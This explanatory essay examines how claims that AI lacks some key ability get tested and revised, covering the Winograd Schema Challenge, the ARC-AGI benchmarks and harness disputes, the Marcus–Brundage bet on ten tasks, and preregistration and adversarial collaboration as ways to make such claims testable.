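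The difference comes entirely from who made the list, since an optimist remembers the claims that failed spectacularly and a critic remembers the others. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus went through an article he wrote in 2022 and marked one statement after another "Still true", including that no radiologist had lost a job to deep learning. The radiologist statement isn't about a missing ability, but an optimist's list of failed claims would leave out all of these statements.

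Bets are also a biased sample, because people only bet when they disagree. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander writes that Marcus offered to bet that he and Ernest Davis would find many reasoning failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he agreed with the prediction. A record of settled bets would therefore leave out a prediction that both sides expected the critic to get right.

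Counting only the claims that have dissolved is like estimating how long cars last from the ones in a scrapyard. But the critic's method is wrong too, because it treats the unresolved claims as if they will never dissolve. If all three do, the record will be eight out of eight and the rule will give 90%. So the same eight claims support estimates from 60% to 90%, depending on how many of the three dissolve, which nobody can yet judge.

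A fairer count would choose the claims without looking at how they turned out. Someone could list every missing ability named in AI textbooks published in 2015, say, and check how many of them machines had gained by 2025. This would also set a time limit. Going by the 86% figure, the next claim will probably fail someday, but that is little help to a forecaster who needs to know whether it will fail by 2029.

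Even a fair list may contain less evidence than it appears to. Laplace's rule treats each claim as a separate trial, but one advance can refute several claims. If language models learned to translate, summarise and write verse because of the same increase in scale, those three successes are mostly evidence that this one increase worked. If a single advance accounts for all five abilities on the optimist's list, the record is one success in one trial, and the rule gives 67%.

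Patel's argument suggests a second way to read the same record. Suppose critics had also thought that each of the five abilities would be enough for AGI. Machines gained all five and still couldn't do most jobs. Laplace's rule then gives an 86% chance that machines will gain the next ability on the list, and an 86% chance that gaining it won't be enough for AGI either. The two patterns are compatible, though optimists usually quote the first and critics the second.

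Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* answers critics who say AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. He relied on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, was nine years old, so he put the typical wait for an equally important advance at nine more years. On the usual version of the rule, the chance of waiting more than *r* further years after *t* years is *t* / (*t* + *r*). The chance of waiting more than three further years is therefore 9/12, or 75%, which gives Alexander's 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years.

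This is a useful reply to anyone who goes straight from "current methods won't work" to "AGI is decades away". But the estimate is very rough. Alexander's list of breakthroughs has nothing between 1967 and 2010. Someone applying the rule in 1976, nine years after the 1967 breakthrough, would also have expected to wait about nine years, but the actual wait was 34. Under the rule, a wait that long had about a one-in-five chance, so the example doesn't refute it. Alexander also chose his breakthroughs knowing which ones had led to LLMs, which is another form of the selection problem.

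### Signs of a fair revision

A critic might say that no machine could translate a novel well without understanding it. If a model then produces an excellent translation, she might still not be convinced that it understands anything. What she says next should show whether she has learned something about the test or is avoiding the result.

| What to check | Fair revision | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
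| Does she admit what she used to claim? | "I said a good translation would convince me, and I was wrong." | "Nobody ever thought translation required understanding." |
| Can she explain the success? | She finds long passages from a published translation in the model's version. | She calls it mere statistics, as she would whatever the model wrote. |
| Could her new claim turn out false? | "It will do much worse on a novel that comes out next month." | "It will never truly understand a novel." |
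| Does she apply her explanation evenly? | She is also less impressed when her favourite rival program translates a famous book. | She only worries about copying when this model does well. |
| Does she become less confident? | She is less sure about the next ability she names. | She is as certain about the sixth ability as she was about the first. |

Optimists should face the same checks. Someone who promised that AI would replace a profession by a certain date, and now says it has "effectively" done so, should be able to say what "effectively" means and what evidence would show that it hasn't.

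The last check in the table takes the longest, because anyone can make one reasonable revision. A critic can avoid some later suspicion by saying in advance which successes would not change her mind. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil puts his median date for full automation at 2040. He also expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If both happen, he can keep his 2040 date without moving any goalposts.

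## What happened when critics wrote their tests down in advance?

Erdil named successes that would not change his mind. Publishing a test and the result that counts as a pass is riskier, because anyone can later hold the critic to it. Critics published such tests for common sense in 2010, for solving unfamiliar puzzles from 2019 onwards, and for a list of ten human skills in 2024.

### Pronouns as a test of common sense

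The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. He wanted a test that was trivial to score and hard to cheat. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives his best-known example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." A machine has to say whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. If "large" becomes "small", the answer switches. People get both versions right without noticing any ambiguity, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers.

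The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that always picks the nearer noun will be right about half the time, the same as guessing. Levesque also ruled out sentences that can be solved by word association, such as "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

Guessing scores 50% and people score about 95%. Under the original rules, a machine could claim human-level ability only if it got close to 100%. Levesque and the colleagues who developed the test with him, including Ernest Davis, thought a pass would show that a machine had a reasonable amount of common sense and could behave intelligently.

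Several researchers doubted the challenge years before any machine did well at it. In February 2011 Hofstadter, whose own test had failed when Deep Blue played superb chess, warned Davis by email that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and do nothing for the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy said a smart graduate student could probably find a way to solve the challenge. In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the organisers whether passing would be enough to convince them that a system was intelligent.

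The table combines the timeline in the paper by Kocijan and colleagues with a 2018 score from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023).

| Date | Best score | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58% | 60 similar pronoun questions, mostly from published text |
| 2018 | 57.1% | The original collection of 285 |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | 273 of the original questions |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | The same 273 |

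The systems that did well in 2019 were language models trained first on huge amounts of text and then on similar questions. Vid Kocijan, who built the one that scored 72.5%, was a graduate student, as Hovy had predicted.

Some of the questions were flawed. Simple word statistics could solve 37 of the 273, such as one that asks whether a fallen tree or the roof it crashed through needs to be repaired. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would expect to score

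(37 + 0.5 × 236) / 273 ≈ 0.57,

or 57%, about the same as the first program to beat chance. These flaws therefore can't explain a score of 90%. Other researchers, Elazar and colleagues, found stronger evidence of a shortcut in 2021. They made the scoring stricter and corrected for flaws in the questions and for what the models had picked up in training, and the scores dropped significantly.

Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Marcus, called the defeat "sobering". They wrote that they had been wrong to assume a machine needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. In their view, the test was easy for people and easy to score but did not measure common sense, which remained a major unsolved problem. They also doubted that any large set of short, similar questions could measure it, because developers can always train a system on questions of the same kind.

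This was mostly a fair revision, since they admitted their mistake and had independent evidence for their explanation. They were vaguer about what would convince them next. They suggested harder tasks, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions, but gave no pass mark for either. Davis had also collected 157 benchmarks of common sense. With that many, a critic can easily find one that machines fail, and an optimist can find one that machines pass.

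Another possible explanation is that resolving pronouns does require some common sense, and language models had acquired some. Kocijan and colleagues say Hofstadter's warning proved correct. But the same general method, training on vast amounts of text, later produced ChatGPT, and in 2023 Hofstadter credited ChatGPT with ideas and a kind of thinking. A score of 90.1% is compatible with both explanations, and the challenge had no rule for choosing between them.

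### Three versions of ARC-AGI

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how many skills it already has. A machine that has practised a game millions of times may play it brilliantly but be slow to learn another. To test this, Chollet created a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every closed shape. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers should not help.

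Chollet used the results to argue that making language models bigger would not produce general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he pointed out that GPT-4.5, though much larger than its predecessors, scored only about 10%, while people consistently scored above 95%.

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
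| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation |
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Winner of the annual competition | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 with software by the company Poetiq | 75%, on public puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Winner of the annual competition | 91.25% |
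| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

Language models took four years to get from 0% to 5% on the first version. At that rate they would have needed 68 years in total to reach 85%, but o3 passed that score before the end of 2024. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet called the result "surprising and important" and said people would have to update their intuitions about what AI can do.

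Chollet's claim that bigger models alone would not be enough has held up well. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop to run the tests, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the newest language models still did badly on the first version when they could not work through a problem at length before answering. But the claim did not show that success was far off, because developers changed the method by building reasoning models, such as o3, that do this.

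The second version, launched in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but made solvers combine several rules. People took about 300 seconds on the average puzzle, up from 30. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives the average human score as 60%. To win the main prize, a program had to solve 85% of a secret set of puzzles within strict limits on computing power, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 24% among the 1,455 teams that competed in 2025. Commercial models faced no such limits and improved much faster. Poetiq scored 75% for less than $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

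The foundation, usually called ARC Prize, gave two reasons for replacing the grids. It wanted to test abilities that static puzzles can't, such as exploring an unfamiliar place and working out what to aim for. It also suspected that models had trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the colours by their standard ARC-AGI numbers, although its instructions mentioned neither the test nor the numbering. Chollet called the labs' approach "preemptive brute forcing" in a Fast Company interview quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*.

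The Gemini example shows that the model had seen ARC-AGI material, but not how much this raised its score. Private test sets help to answer that question. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the competitor Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in December 2026. Chen can't have memorised those answers, although training on similar puzzles could still have helped.

### How people and machines compare on ARC-AGI-3

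ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and each game's later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. To score each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the machine needed, then squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

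Later levels count for more, so similar totals can reflect different performance. A machine that finishes every level but always takes 26% more actions than the human baseline will score about 63%. A machine that matches the baseline on the first four levels of every five-level game but never finishes the last will score 67%.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean a typical person would score 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A machine that scores 100% therefore does much better than an average person at this task.

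ARC Prize also wrote down what would count as beating the test. An AI system has to match or exceed human efficiency, averaged over private games it hasn't seen before. The rule doesn't specify which harness the system may use.

### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to write, but it loses its private reasoning after each action. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

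In July, OpenAI had complained about the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol had a list of recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

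ARC Prize had good reasons for using a minimal harness. It wanted to compare models from different companies under the same conditions and avoid crediting a model for the ingenuity of the people who wrote its software. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built after studying three of the public games. In another game it scored 0% both ways, so the harness didn't help with every new game.

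That objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's own reasoning and contains no strategies for playing. OpenAI uses the same settings in its ordinary products. People taking the test also remember their recent reasoning, so comparing the model with them seems fairer if it can do the same. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with only the notes it chooses to keep.

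The Standard score is better for comparing one company's model with another's when both have the same tools. The adapter score is better for finding out whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person, which is what the passing rule tests. Astra passed by that rule, at least on the 55 private games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models. When Astra used the adapter and was set to its highest reasoning level, it needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of game levels.

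The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. Sol reached only 38.3% with similar memory settings, even though the public games are easier than the private ones. Astra's 99.9% therefore required both a better model and a harness that let it remember. ARC Prize's results also suggest that memory was the main obstacle for Astra, which scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting with the adapter, while its Standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

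Some harnesses do much more than preserve the model's thoughts. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. They reported about 99% on the public games with two Claude models, weeks before Astra's release. But anyone can study those games while designing a harness. ARC Prize released software that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves, to show how little a high score means.

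Newer models have narrowed the gap but haven't closed it. Faisal reports that by December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%. In the open competition, where programs run without internet access on limited hardware, the winner scored 72.56% on the secret games, and the $700,000 grand prize remained unclaimed.

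A system can learn these games without changing its weights during play. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents tested guesses about each game's rules, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files they could read later. This is a more elaborate version of the bookkeeper's file of corrections, though each game lasts a few hours at most.

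### Did ARC Prize move the goalposts?

ARC Prize changed its reporting policy in favour of the AI systems. In March 2026 it said its official leaderboard would not use a harness. In September, five weeks after OpenAI complained, it published Astra's results and announced that it would report scores both with and without a harness from then on. It labelled the two scores clearly, so readers who prefer the original conditions can still use the lower score, obtained without a harness.

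ARC Prize also refused to call Astra AGI. This was consistent with what it had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that a top score would not be proof of AGI. It treats success on the games as necessary but not sufficient for AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Someone starting a new job faces unclear goals and colleagues who change their minds, so a system might learn every game quickly and still be slow to learn most jobs.

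ARC Prize's definition of AGI has stayed close to the idea of intelligence that Chollet proposed in 2019, but its tests have changed, and it says openly that they will keep changing. It describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target" and builds each new test to measure what is left. This means that no single score can refute the claim that a gap remains. Critics could fairly ask what would end the series. It might end when nobody can find anything that people learn easily and machines don't.

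The next version may make that answer harder to use. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what it calls the "invention gap", the ability to create new ideas. Earlier versions used tasks that members of the public could do without training. Most people don't invent important new ideas on request, so a test of invention could demand more of machines than a typical person can do. That will depend on how ARC Prize chooses its human baseline.

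Before any model had done well on ARC-AGI-3, a contributor to the forum thread that quoted Chollet predicted that language models would score highly, believers would announce AGI, cynics would list the models' failures, and Chollet would say companies had gamed the test and release ARC-AGI-4. Nearly all of this happened, including the announcements of AGI. But ARC Prize did not say that OpenAI had gamed the test. It called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" and admitted that one of its predictions had failed. It had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even once AI could finish the games.

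In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written on the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and predicted "loads of problems" on open-ended real-world tasks. He was also delighted that Astra had written compact symbolic descriptions of the games, recording where objects were and what each action did. He felt vindicated because he had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds symbolic models of the world.

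Astra's notes support Marcus's view that such models are useful, but they also weaken any claim that today's AI lacks them. Whether they support his view of how to build AI depends on where the ability came from. If Astra learned to write these notes through ordinary training, then current methods supplied the ingredient. If OpenAI added special machinery to produce them, his case is stronger. Marcus acknowledged that outsiders knew little about how the system works, and said the key question was how robust the ability is.

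### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

Marcus had already agreed to a broader test. On 30 December 2024 he and Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, published a bet on ten tasks. They wrote in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success on eight of them would be "strong evidence" that AI had become general. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

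If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. They later pledged to donate these amounts whoever wins, so the bet really decides who chooses where the money goes. If Brundage cared only about that, he would need to be at least

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 0.91,

or 91%, sure of winning for the bet to be worthwhile. The same odds would suit Marcus even if he thought Brundage had a 90% chance. The bet therefore shows that Brundage was very confident but says almost nothing about how confident Marcus was, as the two men pointed out themselves. In January 2025 a small group of forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

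A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide whether AI could do each task for a modest cost, such as $1 million of computation and ten weeks of one person's work. The tasks can't all go to separate specialised systems, though some tailoring is allowed. The judges can take months to decide, so the third column below is a provisional assessment as of December 2026.

| | Task | Position | Wording open to dispute |
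|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Plausible but not shown | How to check that a machine knows when to laugh |
| 2 | Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Plausible but not shown | How many mistakes "reliably" allows |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Plausible but not shown | The required quality, which they later set at that of New York Times obituaries |
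| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Probably met | Whether "almost any" includes fast action games |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Plausible but not shown | How many briefs must be free of invented cases |
| 6 | Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Plausible but not shown | Whether one minor bug means failure |
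| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Not shown | Who decides on calibre |
| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Not shown | Who decides on calibre |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Disputed | Whether mathematics counts, and how much help is too much |
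| 10 | Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Close | Which proofs qualify |

Task 4 has the strongest evidence. Astra's results show that a machine can work out dozens of unfamiliar games efficiently. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data cutoff. Both examples are turn-based, so the judges might still want to see a game that requires quick reactions.

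Astra had helped convert OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check, but that was one new proof, and task 10 of the bet is about proofs in the existing literature. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording, Marcus and Brundage narrowed the task. The AI must now convert every paper in a set of 20 from different areas, and the papers can rely only on results that are already in computer-checked libraries or easy to trace back to them. The amount of extra reading allowed is still listed as "TBA".

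The threshold matters more than most of these details. Marcus and Brundage describe the first four tasks as things ordinary adults can do, the next two as expert work and the last four as the limits of human ability. Seven of the ten don't require a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. Brundage loses the bet even if an AI does all seven, unless it also does one of the other three. One reader commented under the bet that those three require more than AGI. Forrester later made a similar argument when Marcus cited the tasks against Huang.

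Suppose AI has a 90% chance of managing each of the seven easier tasks and a 30% chance of managing each of the other three, and the results are independent. Brundage then has only about a 40% chance of winning. The real results won't be independent, because a model that reads novels well will probably follow films well too. But the example shows that Marcus could win even if AI can do most of the tasks in the bet.

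The result may therefore depend on task 9. AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and some people don't consider it a science. The task also requires "little or no human involvement", and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably fails that condition because Alpöge guided the work for a long time. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof might meet it, but Marcus had already complained that the company disclosed too little about its methods. The judges would need to know what the human researchers did before they could decide.

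### Marcus's other bets

Marcus has put dates on other predictions, several of them directed at Elon Musk. In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk's forecasts about AI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Two years later, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus rejected this in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and an investor named Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stakes to $10 million.

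Marcus was right to doubt Musk's forecast for 2025. In October of that year, the best AI agent scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. But the forecast was extreme, and many people who expected AGI by 2030 would have bet against it too, so Marcus's success is weak evidence for his more specific claims about what language models lack.

He has also bet against Nathan Young on the progress of Waymo's and Tesla's driverless taxis, with a deadline of 31 December 2026. The eight forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet, Gary Marcus vs Nathan Young* (2025) favoured Marcus by about 66% to 27%. The bet is about how quickly two companies will expand, so neither result would be much evidence of whether AI is missing an ability.

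### What the written rules settled

Written rules made it hard to deny what the critics had asked for. Kocijan and colleagues could not deny linking the ability to interpret pronouns to common sense, because Levesque and Davis had published the link, so they had to explain why it failed. ARC Prize had to admit that machines could be as efficient as people in games they had never played.

The rules were less useful for deciding what a pass meant, which is what Boutilier had asked about in 2012. The Winograd organisers believed that a pass would show common sense, but changed their minds after AI passed. ARC Prize said beforehand that a pass would not prove AGI, and repeated this afterwards. Marcus and Brundage have agreed that AI doing eight of their tasks would be "strong evidence" of generality. If that happens, Marcus can still deny that the AI is AGI, but he can't consistently say that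 the result is no evidence of generality.

The rules also left room for argument about what kind of system could take the test. Levesque wanted to test programs that already understood language, but the winning systems had been trained on similar questions. ARC Prize didn't specify in its passing rule whether a model could keep its earlier reasoning. Marcus and Brundage allow "some degree" of tailoring and let the judges set the limit.

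Only the bet has a deadline. Levesque never said how long machines would need to master pronouns, and ARC Prize set no date by which AI would or would not match people at its games. Their tests could show that a machine had reached a certain score, but not that anyone had misjudged how long it would take.

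## What standard would make a missing-ingredient claim testable?

Levesque set no deadline for his pronoun test, ARC Prize's passing rule didn't specify a harness, and the judges of the Marcus–Brundage bet will have to decide how much tailoring is too much. Such terms are much easier to agree on before anyone knows who will benefit.

Suppose a critic says that AI cannot reason about causes. She argues that it only matches symptoms to faults it has read about, so it can't run a helpline for broken household appliances, and that current methods won't change that. The table shows what she would have to specify to make her claim testable.

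| | What to settle | What the critic might write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ability, defined by what it does | Finding the fault in an unfamiliar machine by choosing which checks its owner should make |
| 2 | Whether workarounds count | Manuals, saved notes and simulations count. Help from a human expert doesn't. |
| 3 | The outcome said to be impossible without the ability | Running a repair company's helpline for three months with no more repeat calls than the human staff get |
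| 4 | Human comparison, budget and harness | Technicians with two years' experience, who find about 80% of such faults. $20 and 30 minutes per call. Any harness on public sale. |
| 5 | A date and a probability | A 20% chance of success by 31 December 2029 |
| 6 | A judge | A consumer organisation that neither side pays |
| 7 | Hidden test items | 100 machines that the judge has rebuilt, each with a secret fault. AI must find at least 70. |
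| 8 | Concessions | A signed list of what each result would make each side admit |

### Defining the ability and the outcome

If the critic had said that AI doesn't truly understand causes, no success on the helpline could have refuted her, just as no chess result could have refuted Searle. She can still believe that machines understand nothing, but nobody can work out from that belief alone which jobs they will be unable to do. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, likewise requires developers to define the ability they are measuring and name the claim their results are meant to support.

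The test can either allow or ban workarounds. For example, an AI might search thousands of repair manuals for matching symptoms, which one side would call cheating and the other would call what technicians do. If the critic bans manuals, her claim is only about what a model can do unaided, and she has to accept that a helpline with manuals might succeed without her ingredient.

She also needs a separate test for each of her two claims, that AI lacks an ability and that the lack matters. The rebuilt machines test the first claim and the helpline tests the second. If AI runs the helpline well even though it fails on machines that no manual covers, it still lacks the ability, but the job didn't require it.

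She has to choose whether "human-level" means the level of an ordinary owner, a trained technician or the best technician in the country. A budget matters because a $5,000 diagnosis is no use to someone with a $400 washing machine. Recording exactly which system took the test also helps. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) recorded the exact version of each of three models, and its software stopped the test if a company's server returned a different one. A forecast for 2029 can't name models that don't exist yet, but it can include rules for which ones will be eligible.

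The physics researchers used two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and both companies also had models in the test. Two independent judges are better than one, but AI judges badly overrated some of the work on the Remote Labor Index. In the helpline example, the judge already knows the answers, having planted the faults.

### Could the test have proved the claim wrong?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, argued that a claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it had it been false. Suppose the critic used five machines instead of 100 and required AI to diagnose all of them. An AI as good as the technicians, finding 80% of faults, would succeed with probability

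0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

The AI would therefore fail two times out of three, so the test usually wouldn't refute the critic's claim even if it were false. With 100 machines and a pass mark of 70, the same AI would pass more than 99% of the time, while an AI that finds only half the faults would almost never pass. The result would then be good evidence for or against the critic's claim.

van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, object that Mayo's account neglects how specific a prediction is. In their view, severity matters because specific, risky predictions make a test more informative. The critic could take such a risk by predicting that AI will do as well as technicians on ordinary machines but at least 30 percentage points worse on rebuilt ones. Someone who merely thinks AI is bad at repairs would have no reason to expect that pattern, so it would support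 her explanation as well as her pessimism.

She should also preregister the test, which means publishing or depositing a dated plan that nobody can alter without leaving a record. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that this lets readers judge how severe a test was, because they can see what the researchers decided before they had the data, though it doesn't make the test severe. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* cites a review of 16 preregistered psychology papers which found frequent departures from the plans. Some departures are sensible, but readers can only tell which ones if they can compare the paper with the plan.

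AI researchers have begun to do this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, requires companies to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this beforehand, partly to prevent "goal-post shifting". For *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a paper about what language models say about themselves, the researchers wrote in advance the wording they would use if each claim failed. They had predicted which two tests would rank highest on one measure. Only one of the two tests did, so the researchers reported that the claim had "partially held".

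A critic who writes the whole plan herself may still choose a test that suits her. If her opponents also approve the plan, they are less free to dismiss the result, as *How can we make sound replication decisions?* points out.

### When two rival theories agreed on a test

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration" for an experiment that opponents design together. In 2018 supporters of two theories of consciousness began a large one. Global neuronal workspace theory, developed mainly by Stanislas Dehaene, holds that we become conscious of something when a network involving the front of the brain broadcasts it to other regions. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with how the parts of a network affect one another as a whole, and he expects the crucial network to be towards the back of the brain.

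The theorists met in Seattle in March 2018 and spent the next nine months working out predictions with neutral researchers, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023). A third group of theories dropped out because nobody could find a prediction that distinguished it clearly enough from Dehaene's theory. The remaining theorists signed a statement that the experiments would be a good test of their predictions. *An adversarial collaboration protocol* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out which results would count for or against each theory, and which negative results might only reflect the limits of the equipment.

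*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports the first experiment. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, and asked them to spot targets such as a particular face. They scanned blood flow in the brains of 120 participants, measured the magnetic fields produced by the brains of another 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the brains of the remaining 34, who had epilepsy. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data. For the first two groups, they refined their methods on a third of the participants, added these methods to the registered plan, and then tested the theories on the rest.

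| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | In the front as well as the back | Mainly in the back, so data from the front should add nothing | The front held the type of image, but little or nothing about which way it faced. Its data added nothing. |
| What happens while an image stays on the screen? | A burst at the front when the image appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the image is visible | None of 655 electrodes at the front showed the predicted pair of bursts. At the back, 25 of 657 tracked how long the image lasted. |
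| Which areas synchronise? | The front, briefly, with areas that respond to faces or objects | Areas within the back, throughout | The registered measure supported neither theory. An extra measure found the brief link but not the lasting one. |

The rules were lenient. Tononi's theory passed on the second question even though the back of the brain did not represent a face's orientation for the whole time people could see it. Ferrante and colleagues concluded that the results seriously challenged both theories, but they declined to give a verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

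### How the theorists took their failed predictions

Kahneman had warned the project's leaders that opponents don't change their minds after such experiments. When a result is inconvenient, he said, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they find ways to explain it. The team presented its results in New York in June 2023, and neither side conceded. Melanie Boly, who supports Tononi's theory, said the results corroborated its overall claim. Dehaene joked that he was following Kahneman's advice and said he was happy.

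Boly attributed the missing synchrony to a lack of data. This was reasonable, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas relevant to her theory, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Her side could have asked in advance for a minimum number of electrodes, below which the result wouldn't count. Dehaene suggested that the second burst never came because participants had let their minds wander. Weak equipment was unlikely to explain its absence, because the same part of the brain had responded strongly when the images appeared. His explanation can be tested by having people press a button the moment an image disappears. Their minds couldn't then wander far, so if he is right, the second burst should appear.

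Outsiders criticized the experiment too. Hakwan Lau, who advocates one of the theories that had dropped out, reviewed the paper and complained that the team had not specified exactly where in the brain it would test each prediction. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience, The New York Times (2025) reported. The psychologist Joel Snyder objected that other theories could have produced the same predictions. Writing in Nautilus, the neuroscientist Anil Seth praised the study but noted that it tested ideas about where in the brain each theory's proposed mechanism operates rather than the theory's core claims. Supporters could therefore keep either theory by placing its mechanism in a different part of the brain, as Ferrante and colleagues had acknowledged.

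A critic of AI could avoid refutation in the same way. If AI ran the helpline, she could say that causal reasoning is still essential to general intelligence but that helplines were a poor example, so she has to say beforehand which claim she would give up if AI succeeded.

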